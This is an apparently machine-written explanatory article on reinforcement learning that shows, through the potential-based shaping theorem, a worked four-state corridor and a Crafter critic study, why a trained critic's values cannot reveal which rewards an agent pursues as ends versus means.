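# Why a learned value function cannot separate reward from potential terms, and what this means for reading an agent's goals

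## What a critic learns and what reward shaping adds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Many agents have one component that picks actions and another, the critic, that predicts how much reward is still to come from the present situation. This prediction estimates how good the situation is, so researchers who want to know an agent's goals have an obvious reason to examine it. But it combines several quantities that those researchers would like to separate. One of them is the potential, a term that can take almost any shape without changing which behaviour is best.

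### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. A state s is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard or the text written so far. In each state the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s', with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and pays a reward R(s, a, s'). The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for every step of delay: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, as 9 if it comes one step later, and as 8.1 a step after that. The discounted sum of all rewards from now on is the return:

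G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards, so it equals the expected value of R(s, a, s') + γV(s'). The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise, without discounting. A position from which it wins 60% of its games has V = 0.6. If it wins 70% of its games after a particular move from that position, the move has Q = 0.7 and an advantage of 0.1, while a blunder has a negative advantage.

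V* and Q* are the values under the best possible policy. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q*. This choice depends only on how the action values in that state compare with each other, so adding 50 to all of them would not change which actions are best.

### How the critic gets its numbers

Nobody hands the critic the true value of a state, so it has to learn from experience. One option is to play the episode to its end and use the return that actually came. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, this target can be noisy, and it arrives only when the episode is over. Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait. After a single step the procedure takes the reward just received, adds the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state, and compares the sum with the critic's prediction for the state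 it has left. The difference is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Suppose the critic predicts 4 for the current state and 5 for the next state, and the step between them brings a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the TD error is 1.5, so training moves the prediction for the current state up from 4 towards 5.5. When the critic is a neural network, gradient descent does this by reducing the squared error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) describes this procedure for networks that predict action values.

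The TD error also helps train the part of the agent that picks actions. If the critic is exact, the average TD error after action a in state s is the advantage of a. A common training rule therefore makes an action more likely when a positive error follows it, although a single positive error may be due to luck.

Language models are trained in much the same way. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes a set-up in which the state is the text so far, the critic makes a prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the value beyond the end of the answer is fixed at zero. The reward comes only with the finished answer, so the critic's output halfway through a sentence is an estimate of the score the whole answer will get.

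In all of these cases, the only reward signal the critic receives from the environment is r, a single number. If a designer gives a reward of 1 for progress on the task and adds 3 as encouragement, the critic receives 4. The other part of its target, the prediction for the next state, is learned from earlier sums of the same kind. Training does not require the critic to keep the parts separate, and doing so would not reduce its error.

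### Ends and means

Even without reward shaping, a value combines what is wanted for its own sake with what helps to bring it about. Suppose a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister. The visit is her terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake. The ticket has instrumental value because it leads to the visit, and it would be worth nothing if her sister moved in next door. But if someone asks her on the morning of the journey how well things are going, her answer will improve both when she finds the ticket in her coat and when her sister opens the door.

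A state value estimates how much reward the agent can expect from that state onward. It carries a later reward back to the states that lead to it, so that the agent can act well long before the reward arrives. A high value therefore doesn't show whether the reward comes in this state or a later one. In the formal model, the terminal goal is defined as whatever the designer's original reward function rewards, before anything is added to it. This definition doesn't settle whether a trained network actually pursues that goal.

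### Why designers add to the reward

An agent that is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal learns slowly, because it may wander for a very long time before it gets any reward. Designers therefore often add a second reward for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping changes what the agent learns to do. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the best-known case, from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in 1998. They trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

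In a small example from Klassen's slides, each step along a row of states gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the end gives 100, and there is no discounting. If shaping adds 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. An agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

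The fix is to penalize steps back. We assign each state a number, say 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, and add the new state's number minus the old one's to the reward for each step. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. The two steps together give −2, the same total as before we added these terms.

### The theorem

The general form of this repair is the main result of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward of every step from s to s' the term

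F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The theorem has two directions:

- If the added term has this form for some Φ, the task with the addition and the task without it have exactly the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities and whatever the original reward.
- If the added term does not have this form, there is some environment, that is, some choice of transition probabilities and original reward, in which the addition makes a suboptimal policy look optimal.

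Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless, but that rescales the reward rather than adding a term to it. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier version of the first direction to Porteus in 1975; the converse was new in 1999.

The converse means that no other form of bonus is safe for all transition dynamics, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In one particular environment, a small enough bonus of another form may still leave every best action the best. The original proof also assumed that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might lead directly to any other. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that the converse still holds when the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, provided that wherever two different next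 states remain possible, different actions could lead to them. For example, a designer who knows that the environment is a grid without teleportation, but not where the walls are, still has no other additive term that is sure to be safe.

### What happens to the values

The proof of the first direction also shows what shaping does to a critic. Take an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, and write down the shaping term of each step with its discount:

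- step one adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step two adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step three adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope, and all that remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of n steps:

shaped return = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Jenner and colleagues compare this with a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the route. The starting potential doesn't undermine the theorem, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The final term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. It can undermine the theorem in a task with episodes, where it remains and the agent's actions can determine where the episode ends.

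*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an example with two final states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. Suppose the first state has a potential of 1000, the second a potential of 10, and the starting state a potential of 0. After shaping, the rewards become 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first state for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1). Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when the designer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. The theorem requires this condition for episodic tasks. The condition also fits the convention that a terminal state has a value of zero, because no reward follows it.

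With the final term gone, the shaped return from any state s is the old return minus Φ(s). This holds for every possible course of events, so it holds for the average too:

- shaped V(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)
- shaped Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)
- shaped A(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s,a)

Potential-based shaping shifts every action value in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions and the optimal policies don't change. As Klassen notes, the identities hold for any policy, not only the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original.

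The TD error does not change either. Put the shaped reward and the shaped values into its formula:

[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Once the critic has learned values that include the potential Φ, the TD error and the advantage are the same as they would be without it. Since these quantities steer the choice of actions, Φ no longer affects that choice. It changes only the level of the values, where it is combined with everything else.

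The level can also come from how the values were initialised rather than from a reward. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner whose action values start at the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. An observer could not tell which method the designer had used. Bahrpeyma adds some limits to this result. The proof covers agents that keep a separate table entry for each state and action, and the two agents behave alike only if their way of choosing actions ignores a constant added to all the values in a state. The identities also describe exact values, which a real critic only approximates. A neural network generalises from one state to another, so it may well learn faster or slower under one potential than another, and may make different mistakes.

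In the extreme case, the potential Φ is V* itself, the optimal value function of the original task. The shaped optimal value is then V* − V* = 0 in every state. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, show that the best action in each state then has an expected shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has less, so the agent can recognize a mistake without waiting for its consequences. They regard this as the ideal shaping for learning, and for the agent it is. But it is close to the worst case for anyone hoping to read goals from the critic, because an exact critic of the optimal policy would output zero in good and bad states alike, even though the agent played perfectly.

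Jenner and colleagues give a rule for choosing a standard reward from each family of rewards that differ only by a potential. They choose the one with the smallest overall size in a certain weighted sense. This makes it possible to compare two rewards without being misled by shaping. But the choice is a convention, so the standard reward may not be the one the designer had in mind.

A critic's output for a state is therefore the reward received there plus the state's value as a means to later reward, minus any potential used in training. In a four-state corridor, which is small enough to solve by hand, the same behaviour is compatible with any value function. Larger systems add complications, such as rewards that were themselves learned from human preferences. In each case, the question is what an observer can infer about the agent's goals from the critic's numbers.

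## A four-state corridor: one behaviour, any value function

A corridor has four states in a row: A, B, C and G. The agent starts at A. At B it holds a key, at C it stands with the key in front of a door, and G is the room behind the door, where the episode ends. In A, B and C the agent can either go forward, which always takes it to the next state, or stay where it is. Entering G gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

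We can find the optimal values by working backwards. From C, one step forward earns 1, so V*(C) = 1. B is one step further from the reward, so V*(B) = 0.9, and A is another step further, so V*(A) = 0.81. G is terminal, so V*(G) = 0. Staying for one step delays the reward by one step, which multiplies the value by 0.9. At B, staying is worth 0.81 and going forward is worth 0.9, so the advantage of staying is −0.09. It is −0.081 at A and −0.1 at C.

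The reward function pays nothing for the key, so the whole 0.9 at B is instrumental value.

### Four training rewards, one behaviour

Suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to pick up the key and adds potential-based shaping with Φ(B) = 0.5 and a potential of zero everywhere else. The step from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The step from B to C gives −0.5, because the agent loses B's potential, and staying at B gives 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. The value of B falls to −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, while the value of A is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.81. Staying at B has a value of −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.31, which is 0.09 less than going forward.

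The bonus for the key lowers the value of holding it, because the agent collects the 0.45 on its way into B and a state's value counts only later reward. Anyone who read the critic's output as a measure of how strongly the designer had encouraged a state would get the sign wrong here.

Using V* as the potential makes every value 0, as in the extreme case described earlier. In the corridor, the training reward for each step then equals that step's advantage, so the agent receives small penalties for dawdling and no reward for reaching the end.

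We can also choose the critic's values first and then work out the potential that produces them. Let U be 5 at B and 0 in the other states, and set Φ = V* − U. The potentials are then 0.81 at A, −4.1 at B, 1 at C and 0 at G. Stepping into B gives a reward of −4.5, stepping from B to C gives 5, and the critic's values are 0 at A, 5 at B and 0 at C. Someone reading these values might well conclude that the agent prizes its key. But the agent leaves B at once, as before, and staying there for one step would still lower its return by 0.09.

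| | No shaping | Φ(B) = 0.5 | Φ = V* | Φ = V* − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, A to B | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Reward, staying at A | 0 | 0 | −0.081 | −0.081 |
| Reward, B to C | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reward, staying at B | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| Reward, C to G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, staying at C | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Value of A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
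| Value of C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of staying at B | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

### The general claim

Nothing in the last column depends on the corridor. Take any Markov decision process with finitely many states and γ below 1, and choose any function U that is zero at terminal states. With Φ = V* − U, the expected training reward for action a in state s is

E[R + γV*(s') − V*(s)] + U(s) − γE[U(s')] = A*(s,a) + U(s) − γE[U(s')]

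where A* is the advantage under an optimal policy. Now suppose that U is the value of the next state. Adding γE[U(s')] to the expected reward gives A*(s,a) + U(s) for each action. The best action has an advantage of 0, so the highest of these sums is U(s). This means that U satisfies the equation that defines the optimal values of the shaped task, and only one function can satisfy it. So U is the optimal value function. The new action values are U(s) + A*(s,a), which rank the actions exactly as before.

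U must be zero at terminal states for the same reason a potential must. If U equals V* in the corridor but is 3 at G, the reward for entering G becomes 1 − 2.7 = −1.7, and the agent does better by staying in the corridor forever.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a version of this claim for agents that also get a bonus for keeping their choices random (entropy regularisation). Such an agent takes every action with nonzero probability. They showed that for any such policy, any discount factor below 1 and any function v, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal with value function v. The formula has the same form as the one above, with λ log π(a|s) in place of the advantage, where π(a|s) is the probability of the action and λ is the weight of the bonus.

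For example, suppose the agent at B goes forward 90% of the time, λ is 1, and we want a value of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere. The reward must then be ln 0.9 + 5 = 4.89 for going forward and ln 0.1 + 5 − 4.5 = −1.80 for staying. A different v would give different rewards, but the agent would still go forward 90% of the time. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing one such agent leaves one number per state undetermined.

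### State values on their own

A critic can still hold some information about reward, and how much depends on what else the observer knows.

Suppose the observer has only the three outputs 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and doesn't know how the states connect, what the agent does in them or which γ the designer used. These outputs don't determine the reward. They fit the corridor, but they also fit an agent with γ = 0 that receives an immediate reward of 0.81, 0.9 or 1. They also fit an agent with γ = 0.9 that never moves and receives 0.081, 0.09 or 0.1 at every step forever, since a constant reward r adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is 10r. In the corridor, A and B have value only because they lead to something else, whereas for the agent that never moves, each state's value comes entirely from its own reward.

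*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that state values do determine the reward if the reward depends only on the present state and the observer knows the policy and the environment. The reward is then V(s) minus γ times the expected value of the next state. In the unshaped corridor this gives 0 at A, 0 at B and 1 at C.

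But the assumption is false there. The agent is actually rewarded for leaving C through the door and gets nothing for staying. If every step at C earned a reward of 1, an agent could stay forever and collect 10, so going forward would be a mistake. An observer who knows that the agent acts optimally can therefore tell that something is wrong. The same error could easily go unnoticed with a less competent agent in a larger environment.

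### From action values back to the training reward

Action values hold more. An observer who knows γ, the policy and the transition probabilities can subtract the discounted value of the next state and is left with the reward for the step:

expected reward = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]

The inverse Bellman step recovers the rewards in the table from the critic trained with Φ(B) = 0.5. The critic's action value for going forward from A is 0.81 and its value for B is 0.4, or 0.36 after discounting, so the reward for that step was 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 for going forward from B and 0.31 − 0.36 = −0.05 for staying at B.

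The calculation needs an accurate critic. If each output could be off by up to 0.05, the recovered reward could be off by up to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, which is more than the penalty for staying at B. Values are sums over many steps, so the reward for one step is often a small difference between two values.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the exact action values of a known policy determine the expected reward of every action in every state, and nothing else about the reward. The same holds for optimal action values. Action values therefore leave open how the reward varies with the state the agent reaches. Suppose the floor at B is slippery, so going forward succeeds only half the time. A reward of 10 for reaching C and −10 for slipping has the same average as a reward of 0 for both, so the two reward functions give identical action values.

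The two rewards would differ if someone dried the floor a little. At a success rate of 60%, the first reward averages 2 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues show that, wherever the transition probabilities change, you can pick any new average and find a reward that has it while fitting the old action values perfectly. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

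The inverse Bellman step recovers the training reward as a single total. Suppose an observer has recovered 0.45 for picking up the key, −0.5 for carrying it to the door, −0.05 for staying at B and 1 for entering G. One designer could have produced these numbers by rewarding entry to G and adding a potential of 0.5 at B. Another could have written them down directly as the original reward, with no shaping. A third could have started from the small penalties for dawdling and added a suitable potential. For any potential, subtracting its shaping term from the total gives an original reward that would have produced the same numbers.

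An observer may find the first story more natural because a single prize and a single potential are simple to describe. That may be a sensible guess about how people write reward functions, but it relies on an assumption about designers that the observer cannot derive from the agent. The designer's code or notes would settle the question.

### What behaviour adds

The agent's actions can't separate reward from potential terms either, because its choices depend only on its advantages, which are the same in all four columns of the table.

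How much an observer can learn depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where β measures how consistently it picks the better action. With β = 10, the agent at B goes forward about 71% of the time. An observer who knows β can take the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.71/0.29) ≈ 0.9, and divide by 10 to find that staying is worse than going forward by about 0.09. Skalse and colleagues prove that the full policy of such an agent determines the advantages exactly, and the reward up to a potential and the variation across next states described above. They prove the same for agents with the entropy bonus.

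If the observer has β wrong, the answer comes out on the wrong scale. Assuming β = 20 would give a cost of 0.045.

An agent that always takes the best action reveals less. If it goes forward at every step, staying must be worse, but the difference could be 0.09 or 900. According to Skalse and colleagues, the states can still have any values, as long as each optimal action earns exactly the reward those values require and every other action earns less, by any amount. They have to assume that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, so that any action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour.

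The corridor has six expected rewards, one for each action in A, B and C. The six action values determine all six rewards. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices determine only the difference in value between the two actions in each state. That leaves three numbers free, one for each state, and these make up the potential. A perfect agent's choices determine only the sign of each difference.

The agent's scores don't help much either. With Φ(B) = 0.5, the discounted total for walking straight from A to G is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, the same as without shaping. Skalse and colleagues show that a potential doesn't change the returns of complete episodes if it is zero where episodes begin. It does change action values, so combining scores with action values can narrow down the training reward further than either could alone. But both describe the training reward, so the combination doesn't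 show which part of it the designer added as shaping.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if an agent is Boltzmann-rational, any reward that fits its behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, but only in the same environment and with the same discount factor. An engineer who wants to copy the agent under those conditions can use any of these rewards. But someone who wants to know whether the agent values the key as an end or as a means needs to know which of them is the true one.

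### The discount factor

The inverse Bellman step needs γ, and the action values don't contain it. Take the unshaped corridor's six action values and try other discount factors:

| Action | Action value | Reward if γ = 0.9 | Reward if γ = 0.5 | Reward if γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from A | 0.81 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Stay at A | 0.729 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.729 |
| Forward from B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
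| Stay at B | 0.81 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Forward from C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay at C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Each column is a consistent account of the same critic. With γ = 0.9, the agent looks ahead and wants only to enter G. With γ = 0, it cares only about the next step, and the reward for each step equals its action value. Both agents walk straight to G, and their critics are identical. The first agent values the key only as a means to reach G, while the second steps towards the key because that step gives a reward of 0.81 and staying gives 0.729. Their behaviour could differ only if the corridor changed, for example if someone opened a new door.

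This ambiguity is separate from shaping. Even if the designer added no potential, an observer who didn't know γ couldn't tell the far-sighted agent from the short-sighted one. Developers can usually look up γ in their own training settings, so the problem is worse for an outsider who has only the trained network, and worse still for anyone applying the method to people.

People may not discount with a single γ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that weight a reward t steps away by some other rule, such as 1/(1 + t), a form of hyperbolic discounting that behavioural studies suggest fits people better than exponential discounting. In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 and the benefit afterwards gives 30. Before buying, the whole plan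 is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home, which is worth 0.

The inverse Bellman step gives the wrong reward here whatever γ the observer tries. It takes the 1 that the agent expected before buying a membership, subtracts γ × 0 for the next state, and gives a reward of 1 for buying, when the actual reward is −1. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of an agent with this kind of discounting doesn't reveal enough about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

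### Values that came from no reward

So far the critic's values have been exact. A critic that is still learning also retains part of its starting values. Wiewiora's proof that shaping and starting values are equivalent shows how closely this remainder can resemble reward.

Take two learners in the corridor, each with a table of action values and a learning rate of 0.5, so that an entry moves by half of each TD error. The first starts with zeros everywhere and receives shaping rewards with Φ(B) = 0.5. The second receives no shaping, but both of its entries for B start at 0.5. Each now goes forward from A to B:

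- first learner: the error is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.45
- second learner: the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45

Each learner's entry for going forward from A rises to 0.225. Then each goes forward from B to C. The first learner has an error of −0.5 + 0 − 0 = −0.5, and the second has an error of 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Their entries for going forward from B both fall by 0.25, to −0.25 for the first learner and 0.25 for the second. The gap between the two tables at B is still 0.5, and Wiewiora's proof by induction shows that it stays 0.5 as long as the two have the same experiences.

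At this point the second learner has received no reward, yet its table contains 0.225 for going forward from A, 0.25 for going forward from B and 0.5 for staying at B. An observer who applied the inverse Bellman step to this table would compute a spurious reward for each of these entries.

The starting values affect behaviour too. Suppose both learners carry on to G and begin a second episode, always choosing the action with the highest entry. When they return to B, staying has the higher entry in both tables, 0 against −0.25 in the first and 0.5 against 0.25 in the second. Staying lowers that entry only slightly each time, so both learners stay at B fourteen times before they go forward. Someone watching might reasonably think that they wanted to hold the key, but the second learner stays because of a starting value that someone set before training.

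If both learners try every action in every state often enough, with a suitable learning rate, the second learner's value for B approaches 0.9 and the first learner's approaches 0.4. But the starting values fade only where learning overwrites them. At a learning rate of 0.1, 35% of an entry's starting value remains after ten updates, and all of it remains if the agent never tries the action. A well-trained agent rarely tries actions it has learned to avoid, so its table may be least reliable for the alternatives an observer wants to compare.

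### Constant offsets

The simplest potential is the same number in every state except the terminal ones. With a potential of 10 at A, B and C, every step inside the corridor gives a reward of 9 − 10 = −1 and entering G gives 1 − 10 = −9. The values of A, B and C become −9.19, −9.1 and −9. With a potential of −10 instead, every step inside the corridor gives 1, entering G gives 11, and the values are 10.81, 10.9 and 11. The agent behaves identically in both cases, although the first critic might suggest that its situation is miserable and the second that it is splendid. So an observer can't tell from the sign of a value whether a state is good or bad for the agent without knowing where the designer put the zero.

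The step into G needs its own correction. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, including the last one, entering G gives a reward of 2, while staying in the corridor for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent never enters G. A reward of 11 for entering G fixes this, because it includes the 10 that the agent gives up by ending the episode.

A constant offset does not change the best behaviour, but it can strongly affect learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examines how the offset interacts with the starting values. In the corridor with Φ = V*, for example, going forward from B gives a reward of 0 and staying gives −0.09.

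- If all entries start at 1, the first error is −0.1 for going forward and −0.19 for staying. Both actions look disappointing, so the learner keeps switching to whatever it has tried least.
- If all entries start at −1, the errors are +0.1 and +0.01. Both actions look better than expected, so a learner that happens to stay first will want to stay again.
- If all entries start at −0.5, the errors are +0.05 and −0.04. One try of either action is enough to point the learner in the right direction.

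Müller and Kudenko tested the idea on a 25 by 25 grid, also with V* as the potential. Learners with starting values of −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps, although their shaping rewards marked every correct move. Since starting values are hard to control in a neural network, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential instead. This doesn't change any preferences between non-terminal states, but it can give the step into a terminal state a large bonus or penalty early in training, which may mislead the learner for a while.

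In *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) let the algorithm learn the offset. Their method builds on reward centring, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. They treat this as shaping with a constant potential, add the correction at terminal states, and show that the result is equivalent to adding a bias unit b to the critic's output. The critic's value for a state is then b plus a part that depends on the state.

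In a 10 by 10 grid world where every step gave a reward of −1, centring made learning clearly faster. When the only reward was 1 at the end, it made little difference. De Asis and colleagues suggest that centring helps by reducing how far the outputs have to move from their initial values. Centring also improved results in four of five small arcade-style games and two of five simulated-robot tasks, and did about as well as the uncentred method in the others.

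The bias unit adds another split that an observer may not be able to determine from the data. Suppose a critic for the unshaped corridor has a table entry for each of the three states plus a shared b, all starting at zero. If b learns at the same rate as the table, it ends at 0.68, and the entries end at about 0.13, 0.22 and 0.32. If b learns at a tenth of that rate, it ends at 0.21 and the entries are higher. The sums are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in both cases, so the split between b and the entries depends on the learning rate chosen for b, not on the task. The convergence proof by De Asis and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the state-dependent part can't reproduce a constant on its own.

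All actions share this bias, whereas the last layer of an ordinary network that outputs action values has a separate bias for each action. Raising one of those biases favours its action in every state, so it can change what the agent does.

### Where the table stops being a guide to networks

Wiewiora's proof covers only value functions stored in tables, and in a neural network each update shifts the values of many states. Müller and Kudenko sampled the starting values of untrained networks for Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and found that they usually lay between −1 and 1. They did not try to match the potential to these values, because the network's output for a state it has never visited can change at any time during training.

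Part of the equivalence survives. Suppose one network learns with shaping rewards. An identical network learns without them, but fixed code adds the potential to its output. Both have the same TD error at every step, and since the added potential contains no trainable weights, both adjust their weights in the same way. The equivalence fails when the potential is stored in the trainable weights, for example because someone first trained the network to output Φ. The two networks then start from different weights, and the same TD error changes those weights differently.

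It also fails when the potential changes during training. The best policy stays the same, but no fixed set of starting values reproduces the learning process. Because their b keeps changing, De Asis and colleagues describe their method as only roughly like starting the critic at its average value.

In practice, a network's behaviour after limited training can depend heavily on a potential that has no effect on the best policy. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and each step costs 1, Müller and Kudenko found that the agent solved the task reliably with only two of the constant shifts they tried, 0 and 1. In Cart Pole, shifts of zero or below worked well, but the agent performed about as badly as possible with any shift above zero. The task was the same each time, so an agent's failure in these experiments was not evidence that it had a different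 goal.

The starting values are also harder to remove from a network than from a table. Someone with the original table and a log of the updates could calculate how much of each entry remains from the start. In a network, training on visited states also changes the values of unvisited ones, so subtracting the untrained network's output from the trained network's does not isolate what the agent learned from reward.

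## A game agent's critic: what its values say about tools, water and death

Unlike the corridor, Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, is too large to solve by hand. Hafner (2021) introduced it for reinforcement learning research in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent to play it for *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, then changed single features of game states and recorded how the critic's prediction changed. They knew the reward rule, so we can compare what the critic's predictions suggest with what the agent earned reward for.

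### The agent and its reward

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, drinking water, making a stone pickaxe and collecting a diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode. It also gets 0.1 for every health point it gains and −0.1 for every point it loses. Its maximum health is 9. The main agent's reward had no shaping term.

Naderi and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) with a discount factor of 0.99. PPO is a common algorithm that trains a critic alongside an actor, which picks the actions. The agent played Craftax-Classic, a much faster copy of the game, which *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In the version used here, the agent receives a list of numbers instead of an image. The numbers describe the 7 by 9 squares around the agent, its inventory, and its levels of health, food,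 water and energy.

Training ran for 100 billion steps. Naderi and colleagues studied a copy of the agent saved at 10 billion steps, around when gains from further training began to shrink, and ran it for 10,000 evaluation episodes with a median length of 632 steps. It collected a diamond in 35.0% of them. All the results come from one training run with one random seed, so the study's confidence intervals reflect the choice of episodes and don't show how much a second agent would differ.

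### Editing the critic's input

A counterfactual explanation identifies which part of an input would have to change for the output to change. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such methods are under-represented in work on explaining reinforcement learning agents. According to Naderi and colleagues, most existing counterfactual methods examine the policy rather than the value function.

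Crafter suits the method because an experimenter can remove a pickaxe from the list of numbers that describes a state without changing anything else. For each test, Naderi and colleagues used the game's rules to decide which version of a state should have the highest value. They then counted how often the critic's outputs followed the expected order.

| Edit | Expected result | Cases | Held in |
|---|---|---|---|
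| Exchange early and late inventories | The late inventory lowers the value in both scenes | 10,000 | 89.06% |
| Remove the iron pickaxe, the diamond or both | Highest value with both present | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Remove the stone pickaxe, the iron or both | Highest value with both present | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Replace a ripe plant with an unripe one | Higher value with the ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% |
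| Remove water, at different levels of thirst and health | Water adds most when both levels are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Remove cows, at different levels of hunger and health | Cows add most when both levels are low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

A critic with random outputs would pass the plant test half the time and the others about a quarter of the time, so this critic had clearly learned a lot about the game.

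### Why a new tool lowers the value

For the inventory test, Naderi and colleagues took one scene from 20% of the way through each episode and another from 80%, and swapped the 12 inventory entries covering materials and tools between the two. The late inventory lowered the predicted value in both scenes in 89.06% of pairs.

The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it made each kind of pickaxe and sword. V counts only future reward, so the value falls once the agent has received a one-time reward, as it did with the bonus for the key in the corridor. Someone trying to read the agent's goals from these numbers might therefore wrongly conclude that it would rather not own tools.

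Suppose an agent will make its stone pickaxe on the tenth step from now and use it to collect its first iron on the thirtieth. Ignoring everything else, the value of its state is 0.99⁹ + 0.99²⁹ = 0.91 + 0.75 = 1.66. If we edit a stone pickaxe into its inventory, the iron is only 20 steps away, but it is the only reward left, so the value falls to 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83. Adding a tool that is both rewarded and useful has halved the state's value.

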